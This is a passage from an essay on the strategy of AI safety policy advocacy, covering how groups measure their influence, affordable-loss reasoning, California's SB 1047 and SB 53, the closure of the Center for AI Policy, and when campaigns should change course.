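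The two camps disagree less than this suggests about how well evaluators can identify causes. David Devlin-Foltz, who directed an advocacy evaluation program at the Aspen Institute, defended his field in a letter to the Stanford Social Innovation Review but conceded that evaluators can rarely establish precisely who brought about a change. He thought they could still help advocates learn and improve. Teles told Firetail that he favored measurement when an organization uses it to improve its own work, and worried mainly about funders turning it into an audit.

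### Recovering part of the answer

*Process tracing* lets a group learn something from a single case. An investigator lists the possible explanations for an outcome, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for evidence that fits only one of them. In September, for example, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. Suppose their bill contained a paragraph on audits that matched, word for word, a draft a small group had sent one of their offices in June. Coxon's resignation couldn't explain the wording, so the group would have strong evidence that it had influenced the text.

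The match wouldn't show that the bill existed because of the group, or that the senators would otherwise have left audits out, since they might have taken a similar paragraph from somebody else. Process tracing works best on the details of a decision, because few other causes could have produced the same details. A group that wants to use it should keep dated copies of what it sent and to whom, and should ask someone with no stake in the answer to examine them.

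Asking decision-makers is quicker, since a group can do it long before a vote. People with knowledge of the senators' negotiations told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the bill, as LaCasse reports. This is useful evidence that a count of meetings could not have supplied. But a politician may prefer to credit a whistleblower rather than a lobbyist, and she may not remember which briefing first made her take the subject seriously.

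An outside interviewer can reduce these problems by asking legislators whom they listened to, without naming the group, and by including those who refused to help. The Tanzanian evaluation combined interviews with business surveys over five years, so its researchers didn't have to rely on what people remembered at the end. Interviews can show whom legislators heard from and trusted, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the group's work.

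Groups can also pool their results. Ten groups that each held eight briefings a month could complete the 580 meetings in the table in a little over seven months, soon enough for the answer to still be current. If they chose between two shared scripts at random, the week's news would affect both scripts equally, so it would not confound the comparison.

To pool their results, groups would have to use the same scripts and ask for the same thing, which is difficult when one group wants audits and another wants a ban on superintelligence. They would also have to share their failures with each other while competing for the same funders. And they could run out of people to brief, since the US Congress has only 535 members. Pooling is realistic for emails and perhaps for briefings, but it does little for laws, because ten groups working on the same bill get only one result.

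Advocates can get more results from state legislatures than from Congress. If they introduced one bill in each of the 50 states every year, they would reach 870 bills in a little over 17 years, which is far too long for an experiment but much better than waiting for Congress. They would also learn practical things sooner, such as which objections come up in committee and which compromises a sponsor will accept.

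However, attempts in 50 states aren't independent trials, because legislators copy one another, national news reaches all of them, and a company that fights a bill in one state can use the same arguments in the next. If the results had a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, advocates would learn about as much about a bill's average chance of passing as from eight or nine independent attempts. Teles and Schmitt doubted that advocates could try something in one place and scale up what worked, but they noted that state welfare reforms in the 1980s and early 1990s changed the national debate. A state campaign can therefore be worth running even when its result is a poor guide to the next one.

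California's governor has decided on four AI bills in three years. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, signed the narrower SB 53 in 2025, and signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2026. Neither of the 2026 laws contains the "kill switch" requirement in SB 1047. Advocates may have learned to ask for something he would sign, or he may have become more willing to sign as public alarm grew. The record of votes and signatures fits both explanations, and the people who negotiated the bills are better placed to say which is right than someone who has only that record.

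## Affordable loss when others share the loss

The principle of affordable loss seems well suited to politics because a group can apply it without forecasting which of its campaigns will work. The group decides instead how much it is willing to lose on each one. But founders mostly risk their own money and time, while an advocacy group that blunders may also use up resources that other groups need.

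### The rule and two alternatives

In *The Affordable Loss Principle*, Sarasvathy (2006) imagines a man of almost 40 who is thinking about leaving a well-paid job to start a company. He has $250,000 and estimates that the company needs $2 million. If he reasons from expected returns, he studies the market, works out when he would break even, and raises the other $1.75 million before he starts. If he reasons from affordable loss, he decides he can bear to lose two years and his $250,000 and then have to look for a job again. He then designs a company that fits within that limit.

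*Affordable Loss* (Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues, 2009) turns the rule into steps for the classroom. A founder first works out how much she can afford to lose, then how much of that she is willing to lose on this project. She might choose half, leaving enough to try a second project if the first fails. She goes ahead only if the project would be worth doing even if she lost the whole amount, and she keeps looking for ways to spend less cash. She also commits in advance to quitting when the money is gone. The paper predicts that this commitment will stop her from putting more money into a failing project, but doesn't test the prediction.

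Sarasvathy's most vivid example doesn't fit that last step well. In 1970 Tom Fatjo, an accountant in Houston, borrowed $7,000 for a garbage truck and collected his neighbors' garbage for two hours every morning before going to the office. He kept his job for more than a year, so he could have survived a failure. But when the strain became almost unbearable, he reminded himself that he had promised to succeed "whatever it takes", which set no clear limit on what he would lose. His company grew into a waste-management giant, so he never found out when he would have stopped.

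A founder who maximizes expected value needs more information. Let p be her chance of success, R her gain if she succeeds, I the investment she loses if she fails, and S the value of what she would otherwise do. She starts the company only if

pR − (1 − p)I > S.

Suppose a policy group could spend $50,000 on a campaign for a law that it values at $2 million, and has no other use for the money. Then R is $1.95 million and S is zero. The campaign gains $50,000 on average if its chance of success is 5 percent, but loses $10,000 on average if the chance is 2 percent. The group can't tell which chance is right, so it can't use the formula to decide.

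The group could instead treat the start of the campaign as an option, paying a small amount for the right, but not the obligation, to continue. It might spend $10,000 looking for a legislator to sponsor the bill, and the remaining $40,000 only if it finds one. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of finding a sponsor, and then a 10 percent chance of passing the law. Its overall chance is still 2 percent, but the campaign is now worth $22,000 on average, because the group has an 80 percent chance of keeping the $40,000. Splitting the campaign is a good idea, although the group now has to guess two probabilities instead of one.

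With affordable loss, the group doesn't have to guess any. It asks whether it could survive losing $50,000 and whether the campaign would still have been worth running, perhaps because the staff would learn to draft a bill. It can also combine the approaches, since Sarasvathy notes that a limit on losses is useful in the other two calculations. The drawback is that a group can obey the limit and still choose a poor campaign. Dew and colleagues accept that founders who use the rule may start companies with a negative expected value.

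The evidence on whether the affordable-loss rule improves results is mixed. Martina (2019) lists studies that link it to better company performance and to more efficient research on highly innovative projects. The meta-analysis by Read et al. found no clear relationship, but it included only four studies with any measure resembling affordable loss.

### Three premises

The argument for the affordable loss rule in business has three premises: a founder can cap her loss before she starts, the loss falls on people who agreed to risk it, and each attempt is small enough that she can fail and try again. If all three hold, she doesn't need to know the odds of any particular attempt.

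Dew and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that founders can usually calculate what they might lose, even when they can't calculate what they might gain. An advocacy group can calculate how much money and staff time it might lose, but not the political effects of its actions. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes how a woman who had been asked to explain the risks of AI to a California state senator worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. A few months later she learned that he had been thinking hard about how to help, and the conversation helped lead to SB 1047. She had risked perhaps an afternoon, and nobody could have told her beforehand how large the consequences would be, or whether they would be good.

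Incorporating a company also limits what its founder can lose, because the company's creditors generally can't take her house. No such law protects an advocacy group's reputation or contacts. Dew and colleagues mention both as things a founder might risk, but leave them for later research.

The second premise holds for many companies because each partner decides separately how much to put in. In politics, the people a blunder would harm may not know that anyone is taking the risk. Dew and colleagues also predict that founders will risk more when losing feels less painful, as it does with a credit card or a relative's money, and that they will risk time more readily than cash because its value is less clear. Advocacy groups spend grants, which are other people's money, and risk a reputation they share with dozens of other groups. If these predictions are right and apply to advocacy groups,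 the groups will be least careful with the shared reputation.

Suppose ten groups want to brief the same congressional committee. Each risks $50,000, which it can afford to lose. Each also has an independent 10 percent chance of a blunder so bad that the committee's staff refuse to meet any of the ten again. The chance that at least one group does this is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

No group has broken its own rule, yet all ten will probably lose the committee. A conscientious group can't do much about this alone, because staying away lowers the chance of losing it only to 61 percent.

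The 10 percent figure is invented and may be much too high. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, thought advocates could avoid doing harm by staying calm, listening and being reasonably polite. The lack of angry replies to ControlAI's repeated emails supports his view. If each group has a 1 percent chance of a disastrous blunder per campaign, the chance that any of the ten commits one is just under 10 percent. But groups come back every year, and after five annual campaigns the chance is nearly 40 percent. The damage may fade, though, as the committee's staff move on to other jobs.

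Whether the third premise holds depends on how much a failure hurts the next attempt. Founders can often turn to other customers, but advocates who fail to persuade a state's governor have to return to the same governor, as they did in California.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. The Nation (2024) reported that no major AI company supported the bill and that Google and Meta opposed it unusually strongly. Other companies asked for a weaker bill or let their trade associations speak for them.

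Legislators did weaken the bill. The scientist Gary Marcus told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that they had "watered down" the text and its value had become mainly symbolic. Governor Newsom spent a month deciding, while industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied his office. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size rather than the risks of how people used them.

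Exactly a year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the less strict of the two.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models |
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and the developer must publish it |
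| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Dropped |
| Regular outside audits | Required | Dropped |
| Reports of serious incidents to the state | Required | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Included |
| Public computing cluster for researchers | Included | Included |

SB 1047 would have required particular safeguards, whereas SB 53 largely lets developers choose their own, as long as they publish them and keep to them. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally.

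The legislature passed both bills, but Newsom signed only the second, likely in part because it required less of companies and followed advice he had requested. After the veto, a group of experts wrote a report for him that stressed transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener's new version. The opposition may also have softened. An analysis for a California Assembly committee listed several trade associations that would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it, which left room for compromise. According to the same analysis, some groups might not have had time to respond to late changes.

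### Whether the first fight did lasting harm

Soon after the veto, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that the decision had hurt advocates everywhere. Before SB 1047, they could present safety rules as common sense, and their opponents weren't organized. Leicht thought passing a law would never be so easy again. The fight had brought companies, open-source advocates and skeptical academics together into a coalition that could move early against the next bill. Politicians in other countries could reason that if even California rejected a modest law, the case for it must be weak. Opponents could also quote Newsom against any later bill that used computing power to decide which models to cover.

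Most of the people who would bear these losses had no say in SB 1047. *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, treated the bill as the work of an "AI Safety movement" backed by billionaires, including the disgraced cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Blame can spread this way because readers could easily apply that description to a group that had never worked in California. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, drew a wider conclusion of the kind Leicht feared, suggesting that the veto might mark a turn away from arguments about catastrophe.

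Leicht didn't conclude that the campaign had been a mistake. He thought the debate would have become polarized even if Newsom had signed SB 1047, but the veto left advocates with a polarized debate and no law. He was more critical the following year in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, where he wrote that safety advocates could no longer present themselves as neutral experts because anyone could look up which side they had taken on the bill. He advised them not to prepare for another such fight in California.

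Green-Lowe replied that any serious bill draws opposition. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. Most of them worked on other subjects, but at least one would surely notice an AI safety bill during the months it takes to pass. In his view, a later bill would have met the same opposition, even though the timing makes the earlier bill look like the cause. If advocates had warned of disaster for years without proposing a law, people would also have started to doubt that they meant it.

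The two men disagree mainly about whether one fight affects the next. If Green-Lowe is right, a company opposes each bill because of what that bill would cost it, and earlier fights make little difference. If Leicht is right, opponents learn to work together during the first fight and can stop the next bill sooner. Green-Lowe's point about timing is convincing for the companies, which already employed the lobbyists, but less so for academics and open-source developers, who may have had no reason to organize before SB 1047.

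He also doesn't answer the complaint about neutrality. A company's lobbyists may be unavoidable, but an expert chooses to give up her neutral standing when she endorses a bill. She would lose it with the first controversial bill she endorsed, so endorsing SB 1047 made sense only if the bill was good enough and likely enough to succeed. Some of that standing was disappearing anyway. Leicht himself wrote that by 2025 politicians thought they already understood AI and no longer wanted an expert to introduce them to it.

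SB 53 shows that California could still pass an AI safety law after the veto of SB 1047, and that Leicht's advice against trying again there was too pessimistic. The first campaign may still have set advocates back. They lost the audits and the shutdown requirement, and nobody knows whether a first attempt in 2025 would have won them. But groups can share the gains from a failed campaign as well as the losses. Newsom might have vetoed SB 53 if it had come first. SB 1047 may have made it look moderate, and the veto of SB 1047 led to the report that Wiener then built on.

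SB 53 is also a weak test of what Leicht said about party politics. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists two sponsors, both Democrats, and a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Democrats held three-quarters of the California Senate's seats, so Wiener didn't need votes from anyone who saw AI safety as the other party's cause. A better test is the bipartisan bill that U.S. Senators Cruz and Thune, both Republicans, were helping to negotiate in September 2026. Any damage from SB 1047 hadn't prevented those talks, although it took alarming news to start them.

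### The Center for AI Policy

Some losses fall mainly on the organization that took the risk. Four volunteers launched CAIP in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, including mandatory audits of the most advanced systems. By May 2025, CAIP had ten employees and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations, but the organization closed later that year.

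He blamed a collapse in CAIP's reputation among funders. In 2024, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025, eight funders turned CAIP down, and none gave him a specific criticism of its work. Some said they had found more promising projects or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. One reader of his appeal suggested press coverage tying safety groups to their donors had made federal advocacy risky to fund. Another suspected that funders with ties to AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down, but wasn't confident this explained CAIP's troubles.

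Other people thought the causes were inside CAIP, which had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members early amid disagreements about direction. Some funders also set a high bar for all advocacy because they feared a clumsy group would make AI safety partisan or help pass a bad law. These explanations are compatible, and only the funders could say how much each mattered.

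CAIP didn't keep to an affordable loss in Sarasvathy's sense. Green-Lowe called his team modest in size given the money that seemed to be available in 2024, so he was relying on a forecast of future donations. Donations then fell by more than half. A founder following the rule would have hired only the people she could pay from money in hand. Green-Lowe argues that a smaller team couldn't have done the work. Two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and offices asked awkward questions when nobody on staff could say which part of the public CAIP represented.

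Later advocates may have shared even this loss. Green-Lowe warned that closing would damage CAIP's relationships with Congress and make it harder for them to get staffers to listen. He was asking for money when he wrote this, but staffers who have lost one contact without warning may well be slower to trust the next.

### When caution costs too much

Dew and colleagues acknowledge that founders who use affordable loss will almost always invest less than a growing company turns out to need. In a market that grows very quickly, these founders may miss the largest successes. The angel investors who emphasized control had no fewer big successes than the others, but an investor who misses one company can back another the next year.

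An AI policy group may get only one chance to influence a decision. Suppose it has $500,000, limits itself to losing $50,000 a year, and expects Congress to settle the main questions within two years. If Congress acts after two years, the group will have spent $100,000 and will still have $400,000 that can no longer affect the decision. The group based its limit on what it could bear to lose, without considering how much was at stake or how soon Congress would act.

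Calculating expected value corrects this mistake but can lead to the opposite one. Green-Lowe valued a life at $1 million when arguing that the benefits of regulation far outweigh its costs, so a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths was worth $1 trillion. By that arithmetic, almost any campaign that might help is worth its cost, but a campaign that sets back a good law, and so raises the chance of the same disaster by 0.1 percentage points, does $1 trillion of harm. High stakes are therefore a reason to spend money faster and to take more care with anything that money can't replace.

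### Counting what others could lose

An advocacy group could set two limits on what it is willing to lose. The first would apply to its own money and time. When time is short, a wealthy funder could raise this limit by agreeing to bear more of the loss. The second would apply to things the group shares with others, such as access to a committee, the standing of experts, or a policy idea that one bad fight could discredit. Before a campaign, the group would list these shared things and ask the others who depend on them how much risk they accept, much as each partner in a company decides what to put in.

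The ten groups from the earlier example might agree to keep the yearly chance of losing the committee at or below 10 percent. How many of them could brief the committee would then depend on how careful each group was.

| Each group's chance of a disastrous blunder | Groups that can brief the committee | Chance that at least one blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 9.8% |
| 3% | 3 | 8.7% |
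| 1% | 10 | 9.6% |

Training and rehearsal would then be very valuable, because groups that cut their risk from 5 percent to 1 percent could send ten teams instead of two. Until they did, the less experienced groups could pass their material to the one or two groups best prepared to present it.

Nobody knows these percentages, however, so when losses are shared, the groups have to do the forecasting that affordable loss was meant to avoid. They could still make rough comparisons. A private question to a committee aide is less risky than a public campaign for a bill, and a former aide is less likely to offend the staff than a first-time visitor. The groups could also treat damage that fades when staff leave as less serious than damage that lasts for years.

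The agreement would also need a way to settle disputes. If any group could veto a campaign, the most timid one would decide for everybody, and all ten would share the losses from doing nothing. A majority vote would be better. Before voting, each group would write down what it expects to happen if nobody acts.

A group that thinks the others are too cautious could still refuse to join. Funders have some power over such a group because many groups depend on the same few funders, and a funder who supports several groups has reason to care if one harms the others. But the funders would have to explain which risks they object to. If CAIP's funders turned it down because they feared it would harm other groups, they didn't tell Green-Lowe, so neither he nor the next group could learn what to do differently.

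## When to change course and when to persist

A group whose bill has failed, or whose funders have left without giving a reason, must decide what to do next year. One option is what Ries called a pivot, "a structured course correction designed to test a new fundamental hypothesis" (quoted in Hampel, Tracey and Weber, *The Art of the Pivot*). Most people use the word more loosely. Jacqueline Kirtley, who studies new companies at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton about a student founder who claimed to pivot every day.

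An advocacy group needs finer distinctions, because rewriting a slogan is very different from giving up a bill. The three people who want outside audits of AI developers, for example, change their *message* if they talk about national security rather than extinction. They change their *audience* if they brief state legislators instead of Congress, and their *tactic* if they organize protests instead of briefings. They still want audits in all these cases. They change their *policy demand* if they ask for whistleblower protections instead, much as California's advocates settled for SB 53 after SB 1047 failed. They change their *mission* if they leave catastrophic risk to others and work on, say, the effect of AI on jobs.

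A group that changes its demand usually has to change its message too, and often its audience, but it can change its message without changing anything else.

### How founders change direction

Kirtley and O'Mahony (2023), in *What is a pivot?*, followed seven young energy and clean-technology companies for several years and examined 93 decisions in which the founders considered changing some part of their strategy. The founders changed nothing in 72 of these decisions. They made a change in the other 21, and only after new information had contradicted or widened their beliefs.

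One company's product was the size of a room and cost a couple of million dollars to build. Investors kept asking to see something that worked, so the founders considered making a tabletop model. They decided it would be a waste of money, and then took a couple more years to find the funding they needed. Kirtley had expected them to build the model, but she doesn't claim to know whether they were wrong not to.

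Each company pivoted through a series of smaller decisions, as its founders dropped one thing or added another. One company that had sold a product to several industries ended up selling mainly a service to one of them. The change took 18 decisions over about two years, including six months when the company had no product and relied on grants.

Opportunities led to changes more often than problems did. The founders of another company believed that their microchip would change the world, until they learned that they could build a similar product from ordinary components. They began to talk about their "core technology" and added the second product before finishing the first. An advocacy group can drift in the same way. For example, a funder might offer money for work on deepfakes, and a news story might make chatbots and children a popular subject. After a year, the group has no time for audits,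 though it never decided to drop them.

Seven companies in slow, expensive industries can't show which changes work. In *The Theory-Based View and Strategic Pivots*, Valentine, Novelli and Agarwal (2024) looked for better and worse ways to pivot among the 261 founders in the London training trial. Founders who both spelled out why their business should work and tested it formally were the most likely to make one radical pivot, rather than none or several. Founders without a clear theory tended to react to events, making frequent changes that fitted together badly. The trial assigned the training at random, but founders chose how much to theorize and test, so abler founders may have done more of both. Making a single pivot also doesn't guarantee success.

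### How supporters react

The Impossible Project began in 2008 to make instant film for old Polaroid cameras. Its most devoted customers, 3,500 "Pioneers", tested the film, publicized the company and bought a lot from it. But they were too few to support a former Polaroid factory. In 2013 a new chief executive turned the company toward the mass market, and it began selling a device that printed iPhone pictures on instant film.

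Hampel and colleagues interviewed 34 of the company's devoted users, and Hampel spent eight weeks in its office as an unpaid intern. Users who had mainly valued the community felt betrayed. They attacked the company online and boycotted it, and some refused to give more feedback on its film. Users who had mainly valued the film were anxious that the company would stop caring about it.

The company responded by explaining how difficult the chemistry was and how close it was to failing. Most of the attackers then left it alone, but none became supporters again. The anxious users either drifted away or resumed their support. The researchers credit the company's candor, which is plausible, but the film also improved during those years and anger often fades. They also studied only people who had reacted badly, at a company that survived, so the case doesn't show how many supporters a typical pivot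 loses.

A pivot made while a company is still mostly an idea differs from one made after it has loyal backers, who can feel deserted. Advocacy groups should expect this problem early, since they often recruit people by asking them to believe in something. A member who gave up her weekends to campaign for a ban on superintelligence may regard a campaign for audits as a betrayal. She can also tell legislators and journalists that the group never meant what it said.

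### What makes a change expensive

How hard it is for a group to change course depends largely on what other people have already given it on the understanding that it would stay as it is. The times in the table are rough guesses for a small group.

| Change | What holds the group to its old course | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Earlier speeches and articles | Days or weeks |
| Audience | Contacts it has built up | Months |
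| Tactic | Staff skills, and grants for a particular activity | Months |
| Policy demand | Members who joined for it, legislators who signed it, the public record | A year or more |
| Mission | All of these, and often the group's legal purposes | Close to starting again |

Many funders make restricted grants, which a group may spend only on a stated purpose. A group with a restricted grant to brief Congress can rewrite its briefing immediately, but it needs the funder's permission to spend the money on a campaign in Ohio. If the funder takes four months to answer, the legislative session may be over by then.

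Signatures make it even harder for a group to change its demand. The 125 British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. If ControlAI campaigned for compulsory insurance instead, it couldn't claim their support without asking each of them again. It would still have its contacts, but the signatures would lose most of their value.

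A group also can't erase its past public demands, which limits how it can change course. If it demanded a ban last year and asks only for incident reports this year, opponents can say that it has stopped believing in the danger or is hiding its real aim. The earlier demand can help by making the new one look moderate, as SB 1047 may have done for SB 53, but the group can't count on that.

### Stopping too early

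Politics answers so rarely that a group can easily abandon a strategy that works. Suppose a good strategy has a 20 percent chance each year of producing a visible win, such as a new law, and a poor strategy has a 5 percent chance. The chance of three years without a win is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, for the good strategy and 0.95³, or about 86 percent, for the poor one. If the group began by thinking its strategy was equally likely to be good or poor, the chance that it is good is now

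0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.857) ≈ 37 percent.

Three years without a win have lowered the group's confidence in its strategy by only 13 points, to 37 percent. If the group gave up every strategy that went three years without a win, it would abandon just over half of the good ones. Its confidence would fall to 20 percent after about eight winless years, but a win in the fourth year would raise it to about 70 percent.

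Even so, another strategy that is as likely to be good as poor would give the group a better chance of a win, provided it can switch quickly. The next table shows the chance of at least one win in the time left if the group keeps its strategy, switches at once, or spends a year switching, during which it can't win anything.

| Time left | Keep the strategy | Switch at once | Spend a year switching |
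|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 23% | 12.5% |
| 5 years | 39% | 45% | 39% |
| 10 years | 58% | 65% | 62% |

The same three bad years can therefore justify changing the message, which takes a few weeks, but not changing the demand, which may take a year. A change that takes a long time hurts a group more when it has less time left. A group that expects Congress to settle the main questions within two years should be reluctant to change its demand, even if it is fairly sure its strategy is poor.

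These percentages are invented, and the comparison is too favorable to the new strategy because a group that tried its best idea first should expect the second to be worse.

### The American marriage campaign

Campaigners for same-sex marriage in the United States kept their demand through years of defeat but changed their message. In *Betting on the Tortoise*, Foster, Solomon and colleagues (2024) count 88 smaller victories and at least 23 major setbacks in the 22 years before the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. Solomon directed Freedom to Marry's national campaign, so he is partly describing his own work.

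Voters were the hardest to win over. By the same account, supporters of same-sex marriage lost 30 ballot measures in a row. In 2008 California's supreme court allowed same-sex couples to marry, but voters took that right away later that year. But the campaigners had other evidence that they could win. Massachusetts's highest court had legalized same-sex marriage in 2003, and by the end of 2009 courts or legislatures in several more states had done the same.

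Advocates of same-sex marriage could have asked for domestic partnerships instead. In November 2009, Maine's voters repealed a new law allowing same-sex marriage by 53 to 47 percent. On the same day, Washington State's voters approved broad rights for domestic partners by the same margin. Both campaigns had argued mainly for equality. A group that judged demands only by results would have switched to partnerships.

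Researchers at Third Way, a centrist think tank, instead tried to find out why people had voted against same-sex marriage. *Moving the Middle on Marriage* (Erickson and Kessler, 2010) reports a poll of 602 Maine voters taken just after the vote. It focuses on the 47 percent who wanted some legal recognition for same-sex couples but not marriage. Two-thirds of this middle group had a close friend or relative who was gay, yet 79 percent of the group had voted for repeal.

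The campaign's main argument hadn't persuaded them. Only 32 percent agreed that separate treatment was unequal and that marriage law should treat everyone alike. When Third Way had asked people across the country what marriage meant to them, many had spoken of a lifelong commitment, not of rights. In Maine's middle group, 55 percent thought same-sex couples wanted to change marriage, while 34 percent thought they wanted to join it. Erickson and Kessler concluded that talk of legal rights made this worry harder to answer, because it made same-sex couples seem to want something different from what other couples wanted.

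Freedom to Marry came to a similar view after analyzing more than 85 data sets from six years of research, and launched a $10 million public education campaign about love and commitment. Researchers also tried the new approach in test advertisements, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The best-known later ad showed four generations of a Maine family around a kitchen table, with the grandparents talking about their 59 years of marriage.

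In 2012, campaigns supporting same-sex marriage won ballot votes in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington. That October, *The Freedom to Marry Hits the Airwaves* (Kooren, Curtis and colleagues, 2012) described how all four campaigns ran ads about building a life with someone and making a commitment.

Opinion had been moving before anyone adopted the new message, though Third Way's *Our Impact* presents the victories as proof that the message worked. Erickson and Kessler themselves noted that the margins of defeat had narrowed sharply over the previous decade. In Maine's middle group, 37 percent said they had become more accepting of gay people in the past five to ten years, and only 8 percent said less accepting.

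The share of Americans with no religious affiliation also rose, from 16.1 percent in 2007 to 22.8 percent in 2014, according to surveys cited in Hunter's *Varieties of Constitutional Experience* (2017). Religious people were more likely to oppose same-sex marriage, and young adults were among the most likely to support it and to have no religion. Hunter doesn't claim that one change caused the other.

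It is hard to tell whether the new message won Maine's 2012 vote on same-sex marriage. Supporters had 47 percent of the vote in 2009, so they needed just over three more points. If opinion was rising by a little more than a point a year anyway, they would have won with the old message. The 2012 vote also coincided with a presidential election, which usually brings out more young people, and President Obama had endorsed same-sex marriage that May.

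A Third Way survey after the vote in Washington State found that support for marriage for gay couples varied with whether people thought of it in terms of rights or commitment. But support also varied with age, party and churchgoing (Belonsky, 2012, *Survey Says Love Trumps Rights In Marriage Equality Messaging*). People who already supported same-sex couples may have been more likely to believe in their commitment. All four campaigns adopted the commitment theme, so no state kept the old message for comparison.

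The new message probably won some close votes sooner. Experiments by Hewitt and colleagues found that a typical political ad changes voting intentions by about a point, which is enough to decide a close vote but too little to explain two decades of change in opinion. Even so, the switch was a good decision at the time, because the campaigners had evidence about why the old message failed and could replace it without giving up the goal of marriage.

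Hunter argues that the campaigners reassured moderate voters by presenting same-sex couples as just like everyone else, but gave up defending the variety of families. In her view, the victory may be of little help to people who want the law to recognize other kinds of family. Older organizations may also find it harder to adopt a new message. Foster and colleagues think the positions and reputations of such groups are often too entrenched, which is one reason they favor new organizations with a single goal.

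Foster and colleagues also examined nine other national victories, from women's suffrage to gun rights. On average, the ten victories took about 25 years of work and at least 40 smaller wins, which gives funders a reason to doubt that they will see results in three years. But the study covered only movements that had won, so the averages leave out movements that persisted as long and lost.

### A campaign that may not have 22 years

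Many advocates of AI safety expect the decisive years to come much sooner. PauseAI UK campaigns for a global pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that he took hope from how quickly British abolitionists changed public opinion. But it took them two decades, from their first committee in 1787 to 1807, to get the slave trade banned, which would be too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon.

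PauseAI UK has kept its main demand. Its organizers think having the demand in the group's name helps them resist the temptation to water it down. The name also makes the demand very hard to change. If they came to think that a pause was impossible, or that a different law would do more good, they would have to rename the group and persuade members who had joined for a pause.

They have been much more flexible about tactics. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed their open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. They have since helped arrange a parliamentary debate, proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and started a campaign for a law on AI developers' liability. Like Kirtley's founders, they have mostly added tactics. Each may be worthwhile, but the group spends only about £100,000 a year, so every addition takes time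 from the others.

PauseAI's organizers cite as evidence that their strategy works that attendance at their protests has doubled roughly every seven months. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, but PauseAI shared the march equally with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, so the turnout overstates the growth in PauseAI's own support. In one of the organizers' hopeful scenarios, a million people march on Westminster, which would take nearly 12 more doublings, or almost seven years at the present rate. They expect a serious AI accident to bring people out much faster, so the strategy partly depends on an event they can't control.

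They have set one clear target, a protest at least twice as large as February's. Missing it would be early evidence against the strategy, and that evidence would be more useful if they had already decided what to do if only 300 people came again.

### Rules for stopping

A group can avoid some of these mistakes by writing down, before it begins, what result would make it change course and when it will check. Valentine and colleagues count clear thresholds like these as part of formal testing. The thresholds should be easy to meet for changes that take little time or money and hard to meet for changes that take a lot. For the three people who want audits, the thresholds might look like this.

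| Change | When to decide | Change course if |
|---|---|---|
| Message | After a few weeks | another version gets clearly more people to act in a randomized test |
| Audience | After 20 meetings | fewer than two people have done anything that costs them effort |
| Tactic | At the end of a legislative session | no legislator has agreed to sponsor a bill |
| Policy demand | Every two or three years | the people it needs reject audits under every message, or audits turn out not to reduce the risk |
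| Mission | When the demand has failed or become law | the danger has passed, or others are dealing with it better |

The rule for audiences is fairly safe. If one person in four would make a real effort, the chance that fewer than two out of 20 do so is about 2 percent. The group could apply the rule within three months and would lose little if the rule was wrong, because it could return to the same people later.

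Deciding whether to change a demand takes a different kind of evidence, because a group can learn little from a lost vote about why people voted as they did. Third Way's poll was valuable because it showed that nearly half of Maine's voters already accepted part of what the campaigners wanted. If most voters had opposed any recognition for same-sex couples, the case for asking for partnerships first would have been much stronger. A group that wants audits can ask legislators who refused whether they object to audits themselves, to the cost, or to the people asking. Before changing its demand, it should also compare how long the change would take with how much time it thinks is left.

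The rules should cover opportunities too, since the founders Kirtley studied changed course more often in response to opportunities than to problems. When a funder or a news story prompts an idea for a new campaign, the group could require whoever proposes it to say what work the group will stop to make room for it.

Rules made in advance can go out of date. If the three people had decided in January 2026 to stop briefing Congress on 1 October unless they had a sponsor, they would have reached their deadline just as dozens of lawmakers were promoting AI bills. They should be free to break the rule, but only after writing down what has changed since they made it and persuading someone outside the group that it justifies an exception. Lawmakers' sudden interest would qualify, but a feeling that the breakthrough is close would not, because a group with a poor strategy can have that feeling every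 year.

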